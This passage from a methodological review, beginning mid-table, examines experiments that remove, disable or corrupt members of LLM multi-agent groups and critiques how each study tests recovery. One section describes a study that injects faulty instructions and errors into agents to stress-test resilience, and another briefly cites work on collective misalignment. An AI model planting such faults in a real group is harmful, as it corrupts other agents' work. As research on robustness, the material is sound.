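| Hub | Score falls with the number of copies cut off, and stays down | Recovers only if the hub has a standby | Returns if the others can still reach one another; isolated parts may settle differently | Falls, then rises as agents open new channels |
| Agents that took over after a first loss | Score falls to the level expected for fewer copies | No recovery without another standby | Recovers by the same rule until too few agents are left | Recovers by yet another route |
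| Coordinator | Next loss costs the same as before | Next loss costs the same if the monitor is independent | Next loss costs the same if the rule doesn't need the coordinator | Recovery continues if others can replan, and stops if only the coordinator could |
| Means of noticing | No effect on the next loss | Standby never starts | No effect unless the rule uses the hidden signal | Recovery waits until agents notice in another way |

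Removing any agent also reduces the amount of work the group can do, and important agents tend to be busy. A large drop in performance may therefore reflect the missing work rather than the agent's special position. The basic remedy is to compare the effect of removing the target with that of removing an equally busy agent elsewhere in the group, but each target also needs its own specific control.

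### Hubs and ordinary members

A *hub* is an agent with many more connections than most. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared removing hubs with removing nodes at random. In a network where a few nodes have most of the links, removing a random 5% of the nodes barely changed the typical distance between the rest, but removing the best-connected 5% roughly doubled it. In a network whose nodes all had similar numbers of links, the choice of nodes made little difference.

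The surviving nodes in these simulations could not form new links, so the results show what to expect from a group that doesn't respond to the loss. For a group of agents, the experimenter can calculate who can still reach whom through the remaining links after the hub is removed, and then see whether the group does better than those links would allow. An adaptive group may do as badly as the simulated network at first, then improve as agents begin to contact one another directly. This is possible only if the messaging software lets agents write to others besides the hub.

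To separate the effect of losing the hub's connections from that of losing its work, the experimenter can leave the hub running and cut most of its channels. If this harms the group as much as removing the hub, the lost connections explain the harm from removal. If it does much less harm, the loss of the hub's own work explains most of it.

### The agents that took over

After the experimenter removes the checker, the records may show that the researcher now recalculates the figures and the coordinator compares them. The experimenter can then remove the researcher too, to test whether the recovery depended on that particular agent.

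Repeating this step is a good way to exhaust a group's prepared fallbacks. A group with two will recover from the first two losses and fail after the third, however much time it has. A group that devises its own procedures has no such fixed limit, but it runs short of members. To keep the number of agents constant while closing each new route, the experimenter can add a newcomer after each removal, with the same model and tools but no notes about earlier procedures.

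If no new agents join, differences in capacity are especially likely to confound this test. The researcher is now doing its old job and part of the checker's, so removing it takes away more work than removing the checker did. A fair comparison is with another agent that is as busy as the researcher once the checker is gone.

Charbonneau and colleagues' ant colonies, in which idle ants replaced the busiest ones, would be a good place to test the idea. Removing those replacements, and then their replacements, would show how large the reserve was. If the ants only follow fixed thresholds, each new group should be less responsive than the last, until the colony's work begins to suffer.

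### The coordinator

Unlike a hub, which may only pass messages on, a coordinator decides who does what. If the coordinator does all the replanning, removing it should also remove the group's ability to recover. The group will lose the coordinator's ordinary work too, so the experimenter needs four runs to separate the two effects. The figures in this invented example are the number of accurate reports out of 100.

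| | Checker present | Checker removed | Cost of losing the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator present | 90 | 85 | 5 |
| Coordinator removed | 70 | 30 | 40 |

When an otherwise intact group loses its coordinator, it produces 20 fewer reports, which is the value of the coordinator's ordinary work. Losing the checker reduces output by 5 reports if the coordinator is present and by 40 if it is absent, so recovering the other 35 depended on the coordinator. If the loss had stayed at 5, the other agents could have recovered without the coordinator.

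Those 35 reports could still be due to a shortage of time, because the group also has one fewer agent. To test this, the experimenter can replace the coordinator in both columns with an agent that does the same amount of routine work but assigns jobs from a fixed timetable. If the group still loses about 40 reports when the checker is removed, the cause was the lack of a planner rather than the lack of a worker.

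The group may also choose a new coordinator after the first is removed. If the writer starts assigning work before the checker is removed, and performance then falls only slightly, the result shows that the group could replace its planner, not that the original coordinator was unimportant. That replacement is better evidence of a goal shared among the members than any recovery the original coordinator organised.

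### The means of noticing

A recovery that depends on detecting a loss should fail if the group can't detect the loss. To test this, the experimenter can disable the monitor that tracks the checker's regular signal, then remove the checker. A group with parallel copies of the checker should be unaffected. A standby that starts only on the monitor's alert will never start, so the group's score should stay near that of a replay run.

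Attractors are less predictable, because they may not need a signal that an agent is missing but still need some information. The coordinator's queue habit would still work without the monitor, but it would stop working if the experimenter hid the backlog, even though the backlog is not an alarm in the usual sense.

Agents that can reroute may have several ways to notice that a member is gone. With the monitor, they might notice in a minute. Without it, they might wonder after an hour why no approvals have arrived, and if approvals somehow continued, readers' complaints might alert them the next day. The experimenter can remove these signs one at a time. If the agents still recover but take longer with each removal, they are probably watching the outcome itself as well as a particular signal. If they stop recovering once the monitor is removed, a fixed trigger is more likely to explain the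 earlier recovery.

Disabling a monitor may also remove useful work, particularly if the monitor is an agent that reviews drafts. Running the group with only the monitor disabled shows how much of the damage comes from losing that work.

The ivermectin tadpoles show how hard it can be to remove detection alone. Besides their facial defects, they had fewer nerves in the head and tail. Earlier work had found that animals treated with ivermectin can grow extra nerves after surgery, so Jones and colleagues suggest that the tadpoles can still repair themselves but fail to activate this ability in response to internal signals. If so, the drug accidentally removed their means of detecting the defects. But it affects many tissues, and some of the nerves had partly recovered by the later stage while the faces had not. Silencing the relevant nerves in tadpoles with correctable defects, without otherwise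 harming them, would be a cleaner test, and Jones and colleagues plan to alter nerve function in such animals. Blocking one signal without changing anything else is much easier with software agents.

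## What removal experiments on language-model groups have found

Most experiments on losses in groups of LLM agents come from researchers who want the groups to keep working. They usually measure whether the group still achieves its outcome and do little to find out why. Several experiments disturb a group without removing a member, for example by making an agent err or destroying a shared resource. The results can still rule out some explanations, especially if a paper also reports how groups of different sizes perform.

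### A group with agents to spare

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, tested groups of 4 to 256 agents on more than 20,000 synthetic tasks, such as reviewing software security. In one test on groups of 32 agents, Dochkina removed agents at random, removed a hub, or replaced the models behind a quarter of the agents. In each case, quality recovered within one iteration.

Rapid adaptation may not be needed to explain this result. In another experiment in the same paper, groups with fixed roles, running on GPT-4.1-mini, did almost equally well at every size, so losing members may have made little difference.

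| Agents | Quality | Tokens per task | Tokens per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.954 | 3,164 | 396 |
| 16 | 0.952 | 3,200 | 200 |
| 32 | 0.955 | 3,270 | 102 |
| 64 | 0.949 | 3,537 | 55 |

If eight agents do as well as 32, a group of 32 can lose most of its members and still do as well, even if the rest don't respond to the loss. The last column also supports this, assuming that the token counts cover the whole group. Eight times as many agents used only 12% more tokens, so most members of the larger groups can't have been doing much. In a different experiment, about 45% of 256 agents chose to stay idle. AgentDropout found the same kind of surplus in much smaller groups.

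The quality score was also near its maximum, so it had little room to rise. A language model rated each solution from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and usefulness for action, and Dochkina divided the total by 16. A score of 0.955 means that the average solution lost less than one of the 16 points. On the hardest tasks, which involve stakeholders with conflicting interests, groups of 32 and 64 agents scored only 0.614. Removing agents on those tasks would have been more likely to change the score visibly, in either direction.

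The speed of the recovery is not strong evidence either. These groups receive a new task at each step, so recovering within one iteration may only mean that a slightly smaller group did as well as usual on the next task. It would have started that task fresh, with no half-finished work and no agents waiting for replies.

The 32 agents formed a complete network, in which every agent is linked to every other, so no agent was a hub in the usual sense. Unless Dochkina chose the hub by something other than its connections, removing it was the same test as removing an agent at random. Removing a true hub should have been the most revealing of the three disturbances. The paper does not report how many agents were removed or how many runs were done, and it has no comparison group that kept all its members.

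New behaviour after the removals would have been hard to interpret in any case. When Dochkina let agents choose their own roles, groups of eight invented 5,006 different role names without any removals. In the most successful arrangement, agents worked in a fixed order, and each one saw the finished work of those before it and decided what to add. If one agent disappeared from such a group, a later agent would probably fill the gap because it fills gaps on every task, just as the researcher always writes more when the writer delivers less.

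Spare capacity is therefore enough to explain Dochkina's result, but the experiment does not rule out the other mechanisms. To test for them, an experimenter would have to keep removing agents until the group was too small to do the work by its old methods.

### Household teams that shrink midway

In *DRAMA*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed agents from teams that were already at work handling objects in a simulated home. They cut some teams from four agents to three, and others from five to four and then to three.

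The DRAMA system includes a takeover procedure. For each task, a program ranks the agents by how free they are and how close to the task's likely location. The top-ranked agent does the task. The second watches for a regular signal from the first and takes over if the signal stops, a third watches the second, and so on down the list. The researchers call this a trust chain, which is a queue of standbys in the terms used for the news agents.

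In one comparison of six systems, only DRAMA's teams completed their work after losing an agent. The other five systems had no way to reassign the missing agent's unfinished tasks. To compare speeds, however, the researchers told every system the final goal and how much work remained, which allowed the other five to finish too. The table gives the average number of steps until the last task was complete.

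| System | Three agents throughout | Four agents throughout | Four agents, then three |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAMA | 60.0 | 50.2 | 57.2 |
| DRAMA without trust chain | 61.6 | 53.4 | 60.9 |
| ProAgent | 64.9 | 51.6 | 59.8 |
| CoELA | 70.5 | 55.0 | 61.8 |
| AgentVerse, roles fixed at start | 68.4 | 52.7 | 60.6 |
| AgentVerse, roles reassigned | 72.8 | 56.3 | 59.3 |
| MCTS | 92.2 | 77.3 | 88.8 |

In every row, the team that lost a member finished later than a team of four and sooner than a team of three. Losing a worker partway through the job is enough to produce this pattern. For example, a DRAMA team that did 29% of its work at the speed of four agents and the rest at the speed of three would take 57.2 steps. The surviving agents needed to know which tasks were left, but they did not need a new way to do them, because each agent could already handle the objects.

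The trust chain seems to have helped recovery less than its purpose suggests. Without it, teams that lost a member needed 3.6 more steps. Teams of four that lost nobody also needed 3.1 more steps without it, and teams of three needed 1.7 more, so most of the benefit had little to do with losing an agent. The effect on coordination was more specific to removals. Without the trust chain, agents were more likely to attempt the same action on the same object after a loss, but slightly less likely to do so in undisturbed teams.

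Teams cut sequentially from five agents to four and then to three took 52.8 steps. This result can't show whether the time between losses helped, because Zhao and colleagues did not remove two agents at once from any comparable team. Their simulator would be a good place to test this by removing the agent doing a task and the agent watching it at the same time. The next agent in line watches only the watching agent, so it might not discover the unfinished task. If the two losses came one after the other, the agents would have time to hand the task on.

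### Replacements made to order

*MA-Mesh* reports experiments with larger losses, in which agents were terminated at random during software-development tasks at rates of 20%, 40% and 60%. On programs with graphical interfaces, groups with a self-healing system succeeded on 66%, 69% and 68% of tasks respectively, so tripling the rate made no clear difference. In another test, MetaGPT's accuracy dropped from 70.5% to 7.4% when agents disappeared, but groups that followed MetaGPT's plan and had the self-healing system scored 66.9%.

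The scores stay flat because the system replaces any agent that fails to respond within a time limit with a new agent in the same role. The group soon returns to full strength, and the other agents can carry on as before. Because the system creates these standbys on demand, there is no fixed limit on the number of losses it can cover. The new agent gets a revised description of its role, which leaves some room for adaptation, but the work still follows the original plan.

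Removing the components that detect missing agents, or the agent that creates replacements, would be a much harder test because the group depends on them. The researchers assume that all of these keep running. When they removed the self-healing components and combined terminations with corrupted prompts and outputs, accuracy on web-development tasks dropped to zero.

MetaGPT's agents work in sequence and depend on documents from earlier roles, so when one was removed, the others may have received no input and no notice that it was gone. The system's near-collapse therefore doesn't prove that its agents couldn't cover for one another. A test of rerouting has to give the remaining agents a way to respond to the loss.

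*PublicAgent* (2025), a system for analysing public data, provides such a channel. An orchestrator directs four specialists, which clarify the question, find data, analyse it and write the report. The experimenters removed one specialist at a time and kept the orchestrator to fill the gap. Judges compared the resulting reports with those of the full group. Across five models, groups lost 76 to 100% of the comparisons without the analysis agent and 79.5 to 98% without the agent that finds data.

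The orchestrators evidently did not fully replace these specialists, but they may have partly replaced them, since a report that is only slightly worse can still lose every comparison. The specialists were also absent from the start rather than removed partway through. Specialists are not always so valuable. When Lu and colleagues repeated their deletions with models other than GPT-5.4, removing the highest-ranked agent improved success in 83% of settings.

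### Talk about a member that never worked

Agents that discuss the loss of a member and divide up its work seem to be rerouting. In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, El Kandoussi (2026) looked for this behaviour in 208 runs. In most of them, different models used a group chat to plan a project, usually a food-delivery app. The standard prompt gave each agent only its own name and the other agents' names.

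Most of the groups included a version of DeepSeek R1 that the hosting company had withdrawn. Every call to it produced a notice that the model was no longer available, which the software passed to the whole group. Two language models then coded all 13,786 messages. They counted a message as compensation if it referred to the failed model and either noted its absence, took over its work or reassigned that work. After filtering out messages that merely addressed everyone by name, El Kandoussi found 166 compensation events.

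The standard condition produced only 13 of these events in 21 runs, all in six of the runs. Eight were only mentions that the model was missing, two were takeovers, and three were redistributions of its tasks.

The number of events also varied in ways that are hard to connect with the group's needs. When El Kandoussi shuffled the order in which agents spoke, the average rose from 0.6 events per run to 3.5, although the same model was missing. Perhaps the notices reached the other agents when they were more likely to reply. When the agents saw one another's real model names, the average was 2.4. A missing agent called DeepSeek R1 is easier to mention than one with a neutral label, so part of the increase may be a change in wording.

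Three conditions produced no events, which El Kandoussi takes as evidence that compensation depends on the group. Two of these results follow almost directly from the definition of an event, since one condition had no failed model to mention and in the other each agent worked alone. The third condition, which used an empty prompt, is more informative because the failed model was presumably still sending notices. If each of its 15 runs had the same 6-in-21 chance of an event as a standard run, the probability of finding none would be less than 1%. Events still occurred when the prompt left out only the list of other agents or only the agent's own name. Some information about who is in the group therefore seems to encourage agents to respond to the notices.

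El Kandoussi did not measure the quality of the plans, so none of this shows that quality fell after a removal or that a group recovered. A takeover was a statement in a chat that an agent would do something. In one published example, an agent thanks another for the warning about the withdrawn model and promises to check the recommended alternatives, which may only be a polite reply to an error message.

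The failed model had also never contributed anything, so the group had no earlier route through it. The study does show that some models will mention an announced loss, and occasionally reassign work, without being told to. These are early steps in rerouting. To find out whether they matter, an experimenter could let the eighth agent work normally for half of the discussion, remove it with or without a notice, and compare the finished plans with those of groups that kept it.

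### Faulty members and missing ones

Much of the research on resilience concerns agents that make mistakes. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made one agent faulty in each of six existing systems, either by rewriting its instructions so that it would make subtle errors or by inserting errors into its messages. The groups ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and the other agents were not told about the fault.

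Average performance fell by 23.7% in linear systems, where each agent passes its work to the next, and by 10.5% in flat systems, where all the agents talk to one another. It fell by only 5.5% in hierarchical systems, where one agent oversees others that also talk among themselves. Huang and colleagues attribute the smaller loss to the overseeing agent, which sees several versions of an answer because more than one agent has worked on the same problem, a form of parallel spare capacity.

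The comparison includes only two systems of each type, and the faulty agent's job varied among them. It wrote the code in the linear systems, but in one of the hierarchical systems it was one of two debaters, so a second agent was already arguing about the same answer. A fault in an agent that gives instructions can also do more damage than a fault in one that follows them. On programming problems, MetaGPT scored 26.8 with a faulty engineer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager.

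A faulty agent differs from a missing one because the others keep receiving its work. In the earlier example of five voters who are each right with probability 0.7, losing one lowers the group's chance of being right from 0.837 to 0.784. If that voter stays but always votes for the wrong answer, the chance falls to 0.652. When agents work in sequence, a missing agent can do more harm than a faulty one, because a poor draft still gives the next agent something to correct.

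An inserted error can improve a group's work. In one example from Huang and colleagues, a program for calculating Fibonacci numbers already contained a mistake, and the experimenters inserted another. A second agent noticed the new mistake and asked for a correction, and the first agent then fixed both. Removing the first agent could not have had this effect. In another example, the group accepted code that was still wrong because a comment claimed that the bug had been corrected.

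A remedy that works when agents are faulty can fail when they are missing. Huang and colleagues told agents to challenge one another's work and added an inspector that checked every message. In a linear group whose coder had received faulty instructions, accuracy rose from 43.3% to 75.0%, close to the healthy group's 76.2%. *MA-Mesh* later tested this remedy against corrupted outputs and terminated agents.

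| Tasks | Accuracy, undisturbed | Accuracy, corrupted outputs | Accuracy, terminated agents | Corrupted agents detected | Terminated agents detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs with graphical interfaces | 68.1% | 47.4% | 4.5% | 86% | 24% |
| Web applications | 45.3% | 14.0% | 5.7% | 75% | 10% |
| Questions that require tools | 30.1% | 17.6% | 14.8% | 99% | 53% |
| Advanced science questions | 65.2% | 51.7% | 35.4% | 96% | 66% |

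The two disturbances may not have been equally severe, so the drops in accuracy are not strictly comparable. But the difference in detection makes sense. An inspector can only check messages it receives, so a group that handles bad work well may have no way to notice when work stops arriving.

Studies of faulty agents therefore can't replace removal experiments, but they do show whether a group can detect and correct bad work. In Huang and colleagues' study, an instruction to challenge others was enough to raise the linear group's accuracy from 43.3% to 70.7%, which suggests that the agents had unused ability. However, the designers supplied that instruction, so the agents did not have to discover that they should check. MeshHeal's designers likewise prepared the procedure for reviewing and rerouting work.

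### Shocks to a shared resource

In the apple-harvesting experiment by Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues, apples disappeared but no agents were removed. Apples grow back as long as some remain on the tree, so their number can recover even if the agents don't change their behavior. Removing an agent might even help the apples recover, because fewer agents would be eating them.

The experimenters ran nine scenarios, with one, two or three shocks and a 30, 50 or 70% chance of losing each apple on the affected trees. They compared groups of GPT-4 agents with groups of people, each with and without communication. The human groups held up best and stayed fairly stable as the shocks grew more severe. Communication made only a modest difference to them, while the GPT-4 groups depended on it much more.

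If agents do worse without messages, some of their actions probably depend on what they hear. They may be learning of a shock from one another and changing what they do in response, or the messages may be improving a fixed habit. Suppose every agent always walks to the nearest tree with more than one apple. If the others report where such trees are, an agent will find them sooner and be less likely to take a tree's last apple by mistake, so it will do better after a shock without having adopted a new strategy.

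The agents' messages are consistent with this. Both people and GPT-4 agents used most of their messages to share information about their surroundings. The GPT-4 agents also described their own plans fairly often, but neither group spent much time proposing joint strategies or making agreements. A new division of labour could arise without explicit agreement, but the experimenters did not trace the agents' routes before and after each shock, so the study can't show that one did.

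The resilience scores are also hard to interpret because the experimenters compared all four kinds of group with one shared baseline, derived from how the groups performed without shocks. Suppose the baseline is 40 apples, a group with messages normally keeps 44 apples on the trees but drops to 40 after a shock, and a silent group keeps 30 both before and after. The group with messages would score 1 and the silent group 0.75, even though the silent group lost no apples to the shock. Better scores with messages may therefore partly reflect better harvesting in general.

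Every group also went through the scenarios in the same order, from mild to severe, and the GPT-4 agents kept memories from one scenario to the next. If a silent group did worse in later scenarios, the cause could have been the stronger shocks or unhelpful lessons from earlier scenarios. Varying the order across groups would help separate these explanations.

Dependence on messages may be a poor test of adaptation, since people did well even when they could not talk, perhaps because they could see enough of what was happening to adjust on their own. People also avoided taking the last apple from a tree, whereas the GPT-4 groups tended to use up everything by the end. A GPT-4 group could therefore get a respectable score for recovering from a shock and still end with no apples. In a longer version with 1,000 steps and slower regrowth, which the experimenters ran only with people, about 60%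 of the trees survived.

### Replays built for other questions

None of these studies uses a replay control, but researchers have built most of the tools needed to investigate failures. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) presents a program for finding the step that caused a failure. The program goes back to one step of a recorded run, lets the agent choose again and measures how the results change. Zhou and colleagues list several other tools for disturbing agents, including AgentChaos, which alters the models' replies.

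*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) deletes a piece of information that an agent received from earlier agents, along with any repetitions of it, and then replays only that agent with the same role, task and other context. A replay control needs to delete such repetitions too, because other agents may have repeated what the removed agent told them.

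*Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) comes closest to combining replays with targeted removals. It removes different parts of a recorded interaction, including the highest-ranked single item, a random selection and a minimal set, and compares how a target response changes. In some comparisons, the experimenters remove the sources of a relayed message and then regenerate that message, so that part of the group can react. The study examines what supports a harmful response and how to interrupt it, but does not test whether a group that has lost a member reaches the same outcome in another way.

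No published experiment on language-model groups appears to combine replay controls with sequential and novel removals. The table shows what each main study did instead.

| Study | Disturbance | Losses one after another | Chosen target | Explanations left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dochkina | Agents removed or given other models | No | A hub, but in a complete network | All three, with spare capacity sufficient |
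| Zhao and colleagues | Agents removed midway | Yes, without a simultaneous comparison | No | Spare capacity and prepared takeover are sufficient |
| *MA-Mesh* | Agents terminated, then replaced | No | No | Prepared replacement is sufficient |
| *PublicAgent* | One specialist absent from the start | No | Each specialist | No full recovery to explain |
| El Kandoussi | One model never available | No | No | No outcome measured |
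| Huang and colleagues | One agent made faulty | No | Selected roles | Spare capacity and prompted correction |
| Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues | Apples removed and a disruptive bot added | Repeated shocks to the resource | No | Regrowth, better-informed habits or new strategies |

Some of the missing comparisons would be easy to add. Dochkina's groups could start with the smallest number of agents that can do the task, so that every removal creates a gap. In the household simulation, the experimenters could remove two agents together and compare the result with the existing sequence of losses. They could also lock a door that only the missing agent could open and provide another way in that no agent has used, without instructions for finding it. If the remaining agents found it more often than agents exploring at random, and a replay with their old actions failed, that would be evidence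 of a new route, which the published studies lack.
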